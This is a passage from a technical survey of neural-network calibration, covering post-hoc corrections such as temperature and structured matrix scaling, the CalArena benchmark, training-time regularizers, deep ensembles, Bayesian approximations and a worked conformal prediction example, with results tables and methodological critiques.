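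Chidambaram and Ge showed that the error grows with the amount of overlap and with the logarithm of the number of classes, even if the engineer knows the true probabilities when she chooses $T$. The theorem assumes that the network fits every training label and that its logits change little around the training examples. They found large gaps between logits in real networks, which supports the first assumption. On the CIFAR-100 training images, for example, a ResNeXt's largest logit averaged 18.6 and its second largest 5.5. The result is less relevant to models that train on too much data to memorize it. Wrong labels create overlaps of the same kind, which is a concern for medical data.

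Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* that temperature scaling is too simple even for ordinary data. They analysed a simple linear classifier on classes whose inputs follow bell-shaped distributions. Matrix scaling is enough to calibrate the classifier if the distributions differ only in position, but the correct calibration function also needs squared terms if their shapes differ. A single temperature is generally not enough in either case.

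Their method, structured matrix scaling, first applies temperature scaling and then fits a matrix that starts out as "no further change". Penalties pull three groups of parameters back towards that starting point: the shifts $b$, the adjustments $v$ to each class's own multiplier, and the weights $M$ between different classes. With $n$ calibration examples, the method minimizes

$$\text{cross-entropy} + \lambda_b \frac{K^\rho}{n^\tau}\|b\| + \lambda_v \frac{K^\rho}{n^\tau}\|v\| + \lambda_M \frac{(K(K-1))^\rho}{n^\tau}\|M\|$$

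The penalties shrink as the calibration set grows and are heaviest on the largest group, the weights between classes. With 100 classes, 5,000 examples and all the constants set to 1, the penalty factor is 1.98 for this group and 0.02 for the first two. The method therefore behaves much like temperature scaling when data are scarce.

In 1,365 experiments on tabular data, structured matrix scaling lowered cross-entropy by 0.021 on average, while the best version of temperature scaling lowered it by 0.015 and ordinary matrix scaling raised it by 0.064. Structured matrix scaling beat every other method by a statistically significant margin. Guo and colleagues' code for temperature scaling performed poorly in these experiments because it often stopped before reaching the minimum. They fixed the fault after Berta and colleagues reported it.

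Structured matrix scaling improves only slightly on temperature scaling for the kind of network that made temperature scaling well known. For a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, structured matrix scaling lowered cross-entropy by 0.608 and temperature scaling by 0.602, while ordinary matrix scaling raised it by 35. The difference was larger for the much less accurate LeNet, where structured matrix scaling lowered cross-entropy by 0.273 and temperature scaling by 0.134. Overfitting therefore explains most of matrix scaling's poor results in 2017, but a single temperature does correct most of the miscalibration in some strong networks.

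### A different objective: h-calibration

Most of these methods minimize cross-entropy. In *h-calibration*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue that this can lead to overfitting, because the calibration set contains only one label for each input and the true probability is usually not 0 or 1. They aim instead to bring every predicted probability within some margin $h$ of the true one.

Nobody can observe the true probabilities, so the method compares average predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. It sorts the predicted probabilities of every class for a batch of examples and moves a window of fixed length along the list. If the average probability in a window of 100 is 0.30 but 25 of the 100 predicted events happened, the gap is 0.05. The loss is a weighted average of the gaps that exceed a small tolerance. The method fits a function of the logits that minimizes this loss without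 changing the predicted class. With a window of length 1, no tolerance, equal weights and squared gaps, the loss becomes the Brier score.

Huang and colleagues report a lower average calibration error than earlier corrections across a range of metrics, but they acknowledge that one label per input is not enough to guarantee the margin $h$ for every prediction. A window can also contain probabilities for different classes, so errors in opposite directions can cancel, as they do within a bin of the ECE. The objection to cross-entropy is stronger for functions with many parameters than for a single temperature, which can hardly overfit.

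### The CalArena benchmark

CalArena, published by Berta and colleagues in May 2026, is the largest comparison so far. It includes 1,791 experiments, 1,750 on tabular data and 41 on images. Each experiment pairs a trained model with a dataset, fits each correction method to the model's predictions on one set of labelled data, and scores the method on another. The benchmark covers 19 methods for two classes and 19 for more than two, all with fixed settings. Its main ranking uses the win rate, the share of other methods that a method beats on the Brier score.

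On two-class problems, quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on the logits and beta calibration had the highest average win rates, followed by splines. On problems with more classes, structured matrix scaling came first, followed by structured vector scaling (a simpler version with no weights between classes), ordinary vector scaling and splines. On the image datasets other than ImageNet, structured matrix scaling won about 95% of its comparisons, and the uncorrected models won fewer than 20%.

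Win rates do not show the size of an improvement. The table gives the average reduction in the Brier score, multiplied by 100, for tasks with more than two classes. Negative values mean that the correction made the predictions worse.

| Correction | Classical tabular models | Advanced tabular models | Image models | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured matrix scaling | 0.63 | 0.02 | 5.17 | – |
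| Structured vector scaling | 0.52 | 0.02 | 4.80 | 0.33 |
| Vector scaling | 0.50 | 0.00 | 4.83 | 0.00 |
| Splines | 0.52 | 0.03 | 4.39 | – |
| Platt scaling, class by class | 0.50 | 0.00 | 4.52 | 0.11 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.41 | −0.02 | 4.09 | 0.32 |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 0.42 | 0.00 | 4.06 | 0.42 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.45 | −0.06 | 4.16 | −1.46 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.36 | −0.01 | 0.06 | – |
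| Histogram binning, equal widths | −0.13 | −0.42 | 0.29 | −11.04 |
| Matrix scaling | −0.04 | −0.06 | −10.12 | – |

Temperature scaling achieved about four fifths of the best method's improvement on image models. No correction made much difference on the advanced tabular models. On ImageNet, fitting a full matrix would have taken too long, and ensemble temperature scaling performed best. The best choice therefore depends on the number of classes and on how miscalibrated the model was before correction.

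On ImageNet, histogram binning with equal numbers of cases per bin lowered the ECE by 2.8 percentage points, almost as much as temperature scaling, but it lowered accuracy by 74 points. Accuracy probably fell because the top bin for each class contained mostly images of other classes. With 25,000 calibration images and ten bins, each class's top bin holds 2,500 images, of which only about 25 can belong to that class. The method therefore gives even a very clear photograph of a goldfish a "goldfish" probability of about 1%, and gives dozens of other classes about the same probability.

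CalArena covers no language models and does not include h-calibration. Its image section is small and includes many older networks. Its fixed settings may have hurt Dirichlet calibration, whose inventors recommend tuning the penalty for each dataset. CalArena's creators also invented structured matrix scaling, structured vector scaling and quadratic scaling, so an independent test of those three would be valuable. It would also be easy to run, because the code and data are public.

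### How much labelled data, and which method

Fitting a temperature needs the least data. The standard error of $1/T$ is approximately $1/\sqrt{nV}$, where $n$ is the number of labels and $V$ is the average variance of the logits, which also determines the curvature of the loss. For images with logits (4, 2, 0) and a true temperature of 2, the variance is 1.70. With 100 labels, the fitted temperature would usually fall between 1.5 and 2.9, and the corrected confidence between 0.57 and 0.74. With 1,000 labels, the temperature range narrows to 1.8 to 2.2 and the confidence range to 0.64 to 0.69. Very accurate networks need more labels because confident answers provide little information about $T$.

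Histogram binning estimates a separate rate for every bin. At a true rate of 0.9, a bin with 100 cases has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so 15 such bins need 1,500 labels in a two-class problem. Isotonic regression needs a similar amount of data because it also estimates a rate for every step. Vector scaling needs enough examples of each class to fit that class's two numbers, and ordinary matrix scaling needs far more examples than it has weights. The structured versions relax this requirement because their penalties adapt to the size of the calibration set.

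For a two-class detector, Platt scaling on the logits is a sensible default. It fits only two parameters, a scale and a shift, and the shift can correct a general bias towards one class. Temperature scaling cannot correct this bias because it leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged at any temperature. With a few thousand labels, beta calibration, quadratic scaling and splines are also worth trying.

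For up to about a hundred classes, CalArena supports using structured matrix scaling. This method can change the predicted class, but it raised accuracy on the image datasets by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Mattei and Loureiro still recommend temperature scaling for very accurate classifiers, where a changed answer is more likely to be a new mistake. Temperature scaling is also safer when labels are scarce or when someone has already approved the classifier based on its existing answers. With a thousand classes, the strongest candidates are ensemble temperature scaling and structured vector scaling. Ordinary vector scaling should use log-probabilities with this many classes, because on raw logits it never improved on the uncorrected ImageNet models.

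Whatever the method, the engineer should compare the Brier score before and after the correction on labelled data that she did not use to train the network or fit the correction. If the score does not improve, she should keep the original probabilities.

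## Training networks to be calibrated

Most post-hoc corrections assume that later inputs will resemble the calibration set. *ACLS* (2023) gives this assumption as a reason to calibrate the network during training instead. Some training methods discourage high confidence, and others add a measure of miscalibration to the loss. Many of them greatly lower the ECE, but it is less clear whether they still help when combined with temperature scaling.

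### What each change does to confidence

Label smoothing replaces the 1 in each training label with a slightly smaller number and shares the remainder among the classes. With $K$ classes and a strength of $\varepsilon$, the targets are

$$\text{true class: } 1 - \varepsilon + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}, \qquad \text{every other class: } \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

With ten classes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the target is 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the others. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network outputs these numbers, which requires a gap of $\ln 91 \approx 4.5$ between the true logit and each of the others. A larger gap raises the loss, so training does not push the logits to grow without limit.

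Even with unlimited data, a network trained with label smoothing would output $(1-\varepsilon)q + \varepsilon/K$ for a class whose true probability is $q$, where $\varepsilon$ is the amount of smoothing and $K$ is the number of classes. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $K = 10$, a true probability of 0.8 becomes 0.73. The smoothed loss is therefore not a proper scoring rule, and it produces a calibrated network only if this reduction in confidence happens to cancel the overconfidence caused by overfitting.

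An entropy penalty works on the outputs instead of the labels. Entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, is highest when all classes have equal probability. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes a method that adds negative entropy to the loss, so the loss is cross-entropy $-\,\beta H(p)$. For a training example in a two-class problem, the confidence $p$ in the correct class that minimizes this loss satisfies $\beta\, p \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 1$. This gives 0.98 for $\beta = 0.25$ and 0.90 for $\beta = 0.5$.

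Focal loss multiplies the usual loss by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the true class:

$$-(1-p)^\gamma \log p$$

Focal loss on a training example is still lowest at $p = 1$, but its gradient becomes very small as $p$ approaches 1. In a two-class network with $\gamma = 3$, the gradient of focal loss with respect to the logit is 38% as large as that of cross-entropy when $p$ is 0.5, and only 0.4% as large when $p$ is 0.9. Focal loss also isn't a proper scoring rule, so even with unlimited data, the same network would give a probability of only about 0.65 to an event that happens 90% of the time.

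Mixup trains the network on blends of two examples. It draws a random number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, adds $\lambda$ times one image to $1-\lambda$ times another, and blends the labels in the same proportions. A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog has targets of 0.7 and 0.3, so the network learns to give intermediate probabilities. Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2025) warn in *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* that strong mixing can make a network underconfident.

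A more direct approach adds a term to the loss that measures calibration, which none of these four methods does. The engineer chooses the term's weight. The maximum mean calibration error (MMCE), which Aviral Kumar, Sunita Sarawagi and Ujjwal Jain proposed in 2018, applies kCE, the kernel-based measure of calibration, to each batch of training examples. The error of an answer is now $r_i = a_i - \hat{p}_i$, where $\hat{p}_i$ is its confidence and $a_i$ is 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. If the answers around a given confidence are mostly overconfident, the products of their errors are mostly positive and the term is large.

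The ordinary ECE is awkward to use in training because it jumps when a prediction crosses a bin boundary. Karandikar, Cain and colleagues, in *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks*, removed the jumps by letting each prediction belong to several bins at once. A prediction with confidence $c$ belongs to the bin with centre $\xi_j$ to the degree

$$u_j(c) = \frac{e^{-(c-\xi_j)^2/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{-(c-\xi_k)^2/\tau}}$$

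where $\tau$ sets the amount of blurring. With ten bins and $\tau = 0.01$, a confidence of 0.82 counts 52% towards the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, 35% towards the bin below and 10% towards the bin above. The soft ECE uses these shares to compute each bin's size, accuracy and average confidence.

A calibration term in the loss has little effect when a network fits every training label with a confidence near 1. The network is then almost perfectly calibrated on the training set, so the term is close to zero. Karandikar and colleagues use a modified procedure, interleaved training, for such cases.

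### Whether a regularized network is harder to correct

Wang, Feng and Zhang objected in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) that discouraging high confidence can make a network's confidence harder to correct afterwards. They trained a 32-layer ResNet on three image datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and a smaller network on news articles in 20 categories. The table shows the ECE in percent, averaged over five runs, before and after temperature scaling (TS).

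| Dataset | Cross-entropy | with TS | Label smoothing | with TS | Focal loss | with TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.03 | 0.72 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 1.01 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43 | 0.95 | 2.72 | 2.54 | 3.00 | 1.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53 | 1.35 | 2.27 | 1.37 | 2.34 | 2.14 |
| News articles | 20.82 | 3.11 | 5.85 | 5.22 | 3.82 | 3.77 |

Cross-entropy is the worst choice on every dataset before correction but the best of the three afterwards, although on CIFAR-100 its lead over label smoothing is far smaller than the variation between runs. Focal loss also reduced accuracy on the news articles from 73% to 59%.

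Label smoothing lowered average confidence to match average accuracy, but did not match the two at each confidence level. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with label smoothing was still overconfident on the images it was least sure of, even after temperature scaling. A single temperature moves every confidence in the same direction, so it cannot lower these confidences while raising the others.

Wang and colleagues also found that label smoothing removed information about how hard each training image was. They measured difficulty by the point in training after which the network always classified the image correctly. Under cross-entropy, the largest logits were spread widely and differed between easy and hard images. Label smoothing compressed these logits into a narrow range and made them much the same for both.

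To test the opposite approach, they designed an "inverse" focal loss, $-(1+p)^\gamma \log p$, which gives more weight to examples the network is already confident about. This loss generally made overconfidence worse, but after temperature scaling it gave a lower ECE than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, though not on SVHN.

Wang and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by its ECE on the test data, before correction. This biases the comparison in favor of the regularized networks in the uncorrected columns, but may bias it against them in the corrected columns, where a different strength might have done better. The best strength also varied with accuracy. It was $\varepsilon = 0.01$ on SVHN, where the network was right 95% of the time, and 0.09 on CIFAR-100, where it was right 64% of the time. A setting copied from one dataset to another may therefore produce a badly calibrated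 network.

Karandikar and colleagues published contrary evidence in the same year, though not as a reply. They used larger networks and a version of the ECE that squares the gaps, so their figures are not comparable with those in the table. On CIFAR-100, cross-entropy had a calibration error of 9.10% before temperature scaling and 5.36% after it. Adding MMCE lowered these to 4.77% and 4.06%. The best combination was focal loss with a term that penalizes uncertain correct answers and confident wrong ones. It reached 1.57% without temperature scaling, which raised its error to 4.15%.

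Focal loss alone still had a high calibration error after temperature scaling (6.47%), which agrees with Wang and colleagues, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Blanket penalties on confidence tend to lose their advantage after correction, while an explicit calibration term can keep some of its advantage. On ImageNet, the error after temperature scaling was only slightly lower with the soft ECE (1.92%) than without it (2.17%), and the soft ECE lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Karandikar and colleagues also chose which combinations to report based on low error, which favours methods with more variants.

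Later methods try to avoid treating all examples alike. *Selective Learning* (2024) varies the penalty so that it lowers confidence only on hard examples. Ni and colleagues train the network normally, freeze everything except the final classifier, and then train a new classifier in its place for a few passes over the data, randomly switching off some of its weights.

### The effect on selective prediction

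Selective prediction depends on the order of the scores, so a training method that gives easy and hard cases similar scores can make it worse even while lowering the ECE. With label smoothing, a network that reached the minimum of the loss on unlimited data would keep the order, because $(1-\varepsilon)q + \varepsilon/K$ increases with $q$. But a network that fits all its training labels learns the same target of 0.91 for a clear photograph and an ambiguous one.

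The clearest evidence of harm comes from Singh and colleagues, who found that softened labels lowered AUROC on CIFAR-100 while improving the ECE. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues found a similar effect on a version of CIFAR-100 with unequal class sizes, where label smoothing lowered the ECE from 21.7% to 9.2% and their AUROC measure of refinement from 94.0% to 92.1%. On the ordinary dataset, label smoothing hardly changed the refinement measure but raised the ECE from 6.0% to 11.0%.

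The problem extends beyond label smoothing. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues) found that most calibration methods are useless or harmful for detecting a network's wrong answers. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found the same for most methods of estimating confidence.

Mixup is an exception in Hebbalaguppe and colleagues' comparison. On the unequal classes, it lowered the ECE to 6.1% and raised both accuracy and AUROC. For the other methods, the researchers propose first training the network to place images of the same class close together, and only then training a classifier with a calibration loss. With label smoothing in the last step, AUROC rose from 92.1% to 96.7%. Accuracy also rose by 11 percentage points, so much of the AUROC gain may come from better features. With mixup, however, this remedy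 tripled the ECE.

### Refine, then calibrate

If a later correction can remove calibration error, training could concentrate on refinement. Berta and colleagues develop this idea in *Rethinking Early Stopping*. Engineers usually save a copy of the network after each pass through the data, called an epoch, and keep the copy with the lowest loss on validation data. The two parts of that loss, calibration error and refinement error, are lowest at different times. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, calibration error reached its minimum first. Refinement error kept falling after that, but growing overconfidence raised the total loss, so the usual rule selected a copy that minimized neither error.

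Their alternative is to fit a temperature after every epoch and keep the version of the network with the lowest validation loss after scaling. Suppose the validation loss is 0.30 at epoch 50 and 0.36 at epoch 150, but scaling reduces these to 0.28 and 0.25. The new rule keeps epoch 150 instead of epoch 50, which the usual rule would keep. The engineer then corrects the chosen network's confidence. This adds little computation, because each fit adjusts only one number.

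A simple model explains why the minima of calibration error and refinement error differ. For a linear classifier on two classes with bell-shaped inputs, the direction of the weights determines refinement and their length determines confidence. One length always gives zero calibration error, but training doesn't necessarily reach it. Dividing the logits by the right temperature does. In Berta and colleagues' calculations for logistic regression, calibration error reaches its minimum first when most features are informative, as seems to happen with images. Refinement error can reach its minimum first when only a few features are informative. Choosing by refinement cut the loss by up to 25% where the two minima were far apart.

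The gains on real images were smaller. Berta and colleagues trained two kinds of network ten times each on three datasets and applied temperature scaling to every chosen copy. The table shows the final cross-entropy under each rule.

| Network and dataset | Lowest loss | Lowest loss after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 0.983 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.119 |
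| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.120 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.771 |
| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.109 |

On CIFAR-100 the ECE also fell, from about 0.02 to 0.016, with almost no change in accuracy. On tabular data the rule helped on most datasets with at least 10,000 examples, but results on smaller ones were too noisy to show whether it helped. The rule's main weakness is that the fitted temperature can overfit when the validation set is small. The rule matters most for networks that overfit their training data, and helps less when calibration and refinement improve together until the end of training.

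### Calibration in One Go

An opposite proposal, from October 2026, does away with the separate correction. Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, train the network and its calibrator together but update the calibrator more slowly. Write $\theta$ for the network's weights, $\phi$ for the calibrator's and $L$ for the cross-entropy on a batch of training data. Each step is

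$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \lambda_c \nabla_\phi L, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \lambda_f \nabla_\theta L, \qquad \lambda_c < \lambda_f$$

The calibrator can be a temperature, a matrix or extra layers. Kalampalikis and colleagues recommend using the network's own final layer, so that the method adds no parameters. On CIFAR-100, the final layer's learning rate was a hundredth of that used for the other layers.

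The justification for the method is a game in which a leader, the calibrator, moves while anticipating the response of a follower, the network. The theory does not guarantee that the method's simple updates find the best solution. Both players also minimize the same loss on the same data, so the game can change which weights training reaches but not which weights have the lowest loss. Nobody has yet shown why the weights reached this way should be better calibrated.

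The main experiments used a 101-layer ResNet with five runs per method. Each cell gives accuracy and then cross-entropy on test data.

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.77%, 0.32 | 90.50%, 0.64 | 65.04%, 2.98 |
| Temperature scaling | 95.77%, 0.19 | 90.50%, 0.38 | 65.04%, 1.78 |
| Label smoothing | 95.97%, 0.23 | 90.05%, 0.43 | 65.76%, 1.58 |
| One Go, final layer | 95.84%, 0.16 | 89.94%, 0.38 | 70.46%, 1.08 |
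| One Go with label smoothing | 96.25%, 0.21 | 89.92%, 0.38 | 72.67%, 1.31 |

The method did best on CIFAR-100, where post-hoc matrix scaling failed to converge. On CIFAR-10, the method only tied with temperature scaling on cross-entropy and was slightly less accurate, and matrix scaling beat both with 90.74% and 0.28.

Much of the large gain on CIFAR-100 may come from weak baselines. Kalampalikis and colleagues tuned the learning rates for their own method and cut them tenfold every ten epochs, but trained the ordinary networks with a single preset rate of 0.0001. That might explain some of the five-point difference in accuracy. Temperature scaling also performed surprisingly badly, leaving a root-mean-square calibration error of 21% on CIFAR-100, compared with 9% for the new method and 6% for label smoothing. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, had brought the ECE on the same dataset down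 to 1.35%. Kalampalikis and colleagues used Guo and colleagues' original code, which tends to stop too early, and this may be the cause.

The method also saves less data than it seems to. It needs no calibration set, but the experiments still held back 5% to 20% of the training data to tune the learning rates and choose the best copy of the network. An engineer could fit a temperature on the same data with almost no extra computation. The most useful further test would be to train ordinary networks on the same schedule, with one learning rate for all layers, and correct them with a reliable implementation of temperature scaling.

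The method looks more attractive when a network has many outputs to calibrate. On a task with 40 yes-or-no questions about photographs of faces, it raised average accuracy from 89.9% to 90.8% and lowered cross-entropy from 0.23 to 0.21, without needing a separate correction for each question.

### When changing the training is worth it

For an existing network, a post-hoc correction is usually the only practical choice because, as Huang and colleagues point out, changing the training means training again. For a new network, the change that takes the least extra work is to choose the saved copy with the lowest loss after temperature scaling. It also carries the least risk, because it leaves the training loss unchanged.

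Label smoothing and focal loss are hard to justify for calibration alone if a post-hoc correction will follow. A 2025 comparison also found that changes to training add little after such a correction. Such changes make more sense when no labelled data can be spared for a correction, or when they improve the classifier in other ways, as mixup did on the unequal classes.

An engineer who wants to try a regularizer should train one network with it and one without, then correct both on the same calibration set before comparing them. The regularized network would have the lower ECE before correction, but fitting a single parameter may remove that advantage. The Brier score after correction is a fairer test. If the system will pass doubtful cases to a person, the engineer should also compare the two risk-coverage curves.

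## Ensembles, Bayesian networks and prediction sets

After temperature scaling or a change to the training loss, a network still outputs one list of probabilities per input, and low confidence in that list can have two causes. The first is data uncertainty (also called aleatoric uncertainty), which more training data would not reduce. For example, a road camera's photograph may be so blurred that even a perfect model could only assign a 50% probability to a pedestrian. The second is model uncertainty (also called epistemic uncertainty), which can arise when the photograph is sharp but shows a person on an electric unicycle, and the training set contained none. A few hundred labelled photographs of unicycles might remove most of this uncertainty.

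The division is partly a matter of convention. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out that it depends on the choice of model and inputs. Doubt about the blurred photograph is data uncertainty for a network that receives only the camera image, but a radar reading might remove that doubt.

The usual way to estimate model uncertainty is to compare several models that all fit the training data. If two networks both give a pedestrian a probability of 0.5, their average is 0.5. If one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average is again 0.5, but now the networks disagree. A common measure of this disagreement subtracts the average entropy of the $M$ members from the entropy of their averaged prediction $\bar{p}$:

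$$\text{model uncertainty} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

The model uncertainty is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the first pair and 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 bits for the second. It can be low even when members favour different answers. For two networks that give 0.7 and 0.3, it is only 0.12 bits.

### Deep ensembles

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed training several networks separately, five by default, and averaging their probabilities. Every network has the same design and trains on all the data, but starts from different random weights and receives the examples in a different random order. They also tried training each network on its own random resample of the data, a standard technique for ensembles of simpler models, but this made the results worse, perhaps because a resample contains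 only about 63% of the distinct examples.

On ImageNet, larger ensembles did better, with diminishing returns:

| Networks | Error rate | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

These figures do not separate gains in calibration from gains in refinement. In a more direct test of model uncertainty, networks trained on handwritten digits were shown letters. Adding networks to the ensemble made its predictions on the letters much less certain, which is the right response to classes missing from the training data.

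The cost is easy to state: five networks need five times the training, memory and computation per answer.

### Bayesian approximations

A Bayesian neural network replaces the single set of trained weights with a probability distribution over all possible weights $w$, given the training data $D$. Its prediction is the average over that distribution:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

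Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network with millions of weights. A deep ensemble can be seen as a crude approximation that uses five well-chosen points. Other methods try to approximate it with one training run.

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each step. Engineers normally turn it off once training ends, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same input through the network perhaps 20 times, and averages the 20 lists of probabilities. Its weakness is that how much the outputs vary between runs depends on the dropout rate. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues objected that if the engineer sets this rate without using the data, the result can hardly approximate a distribution that is supposed to depend on the data. In their test with letters, Monte Carlo dropout still classified some letters as digits with high confidence.

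The Laplace approximation starts from a finished network and measures how sharply the loss curves around its weights. If the loss hardly changes when a weight moves, many values of that weight fit the data about equally well. The method therefore treats the weights as normally distributed, with a wide spread in the flat directions. Engineers usually apply it to the last layer only, because the full curvature matrix would be enormous. In a two-class problem, the logit for an input then has a mean $z$ and a variance $s^2$, and the averaged probability is approximately

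$$\sigma\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}}\right)$$

This works like a temperature that varies by input. A logit of 3 gives a probability of 0.95 if its variance is zero and 0.87 if its variance is 4.

The formula can also limit the high confidence that Hein and colleagues proved ReLU networks have far from the training data. If the logit's standard deviation grows with distance as fast as the logit itself, the averaged confidence stays below 0.85 at any distance instead of approaching 1. In practice, however, according to Gillis and Trappenberg, the last-layer version detects unfamiliar inputs about as well as plain softmax confidence or worse. It ignores uncertainty in the earlier layers, so an unfamiliar object that those layers represent much like a familiar one can still get a high confidence.

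A fourth method, SWAG, records the weights repeatedly towards the end of training, fits a normal distribution to them, and draws new sets of weights from it.

| Method | Training | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of M networks | M runs | M passes |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 run | one pass per sample |
| SWAG | 1 run | one pass per sample |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1 run, then the curvature of the last layer | about 1 pass |

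### Why averaging lowers confidence

Averaging helps calibration when the members are overconfident, but it can spoil the calibration of members that were calibrated already. Suppose three networks sort images into two equally common classes. Each always has a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, whichever class it names, and their mistakes are independent. On 1,000 images, the average of the three behaves as follows:

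| Members' answers | Images | Ensemble's confidence | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 520 | 0.80 | 512 | 98% |
| Two against one | 480 | 0.60 | 384 | 80% |

The ensemble is right on 90% of the images, but its average confidence is only 70%. Dividing its logits by a temperature of one third would raise the two confidences to 0.98 and 0.77, which is nearly correct. If the three networks always made the same mistakes, averaging would change nothing and the ensemble would stay calibrated. Real networks share some of their mistakes but not all, so their ensembles fall between these two cases.

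*Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) proved a general version. The ensemble's confidence is the average probability that its members give to its answer, and no member gives that answer a higher probability than its own top choice. The ensemble's average confidence therefore cannot exceed its members' average confidence. If the members' average confidence matches their accuracy, and the ensemble is more accurate than they are, the ensemble must be underconfident overall.

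Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, calculate the size of the effect for two classes. They subtract the average of $p(1-p)$ from the Brier score. The result is zero for a calibrated model and negative for an underconfident one. Averaging lowers this quantity by the mean squared difference between the members' predictions, taken over all pairs. In the example, it falls from 0 to −0.077. *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensembles in Multi-output Regression Task* (2023) derives a similar result for networks that predict numbers instead of classes.

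Rahaman and Thiery then measured the effect on CIFAR-100:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| Ensemble of these | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.78 |
| Single networks, each temperature-scaled | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Ensemble of these | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.86 |
| Ensemble with one temperature fitted after averaging | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.77 |

The first two rows show why ensembles have a reputation for good calibration, since early studies mostly averaged overconfident networks. Calibrating each network separately before averaging gives the worst ECE in the table. But scaling before averaging can still work. Rahaman and Thiery got results similar to the last row by applying one shared temperature to the members, as long as they chose it to suit the averaged prediction. When the data change, it is less clear whether to scale before or after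 averaging.

### How the methods compare

*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker et al., 2023) compared these and other methods on six datasets whose test cases differ from the training cases in realistic ways, such as wildlife photographs from new camera sites. It used a signed version of the ECE, which separates overconfidence from underconfidence. On the image classification tasks, ensembles were more accurate than single models and usually better calibrated, even though all their members started from the same pretrained network and initially differed only in their last layers. But the ensembles were mostly less confident than the single models, and tended to be underconfident where the single models were already fairly well calibrated.

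Ensembles did not help on the two text tasks, which both used DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the members started so close together that they all reached nearly the same solution. Results from one model are weak evidence about language models in general, but later work is consistent with them. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, Kirsch showed in 2025 that the disagreement between separately trained members can collapse as models get larger.

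Substitutes for an ensemble that need less computation have a similar problem. BatchEnsemble gives each member a small modification of one shared set of weights, and Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2026 finding that its members behave almost identically. Even a full ensemble captures only some of the uncertainty. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) notes that its members disagree because of their random starting points. Five networks trained on the same unrepresentative photographs may well give the same wrong answer.

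Gillis and Trappenberg still treat deep ensembles as the standard that other methods have to match. However, their ratings combine studies with different networks and datasets, and they caution that much of the ensembles' advantage comes from extra computation. This advantage also shrinks once the single networks are calibrated. Someone who only needs calibrated confidence on familiar data can use one network with a fitted temperature, which takes much less computation. An ensemble is easier to justify when accuracy matters too, or when disagreement between its members will trigger a human check.

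### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of a single answer with a probability. The user chooses how often the set should contain the true label. The method works with any classifier, including an ensemble.

Take the road camera with its three classes and a target of 80%. The calibration set here has only ten cases.

1. **Score each case.** A simple score is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true class. Suppose the ten scores, in order, are 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90.
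2. **Find the threshold.** With $n$ cases and a target of $1-\alpha$, it is the score in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. Here 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, so the engineer takes the ninth score, 0.70.
3. **Build the set for a new image.** It contains every class whose score would be at most 0.70, which means every class with a probability of at least 0.30.

An image with probabilities of 0.55 for a pedestrian, 0.35 for a cyclist and 0.10 for an empty road gets the set {pedestrian, cyclist}. A clearer image with probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 gets {pedestrian}.

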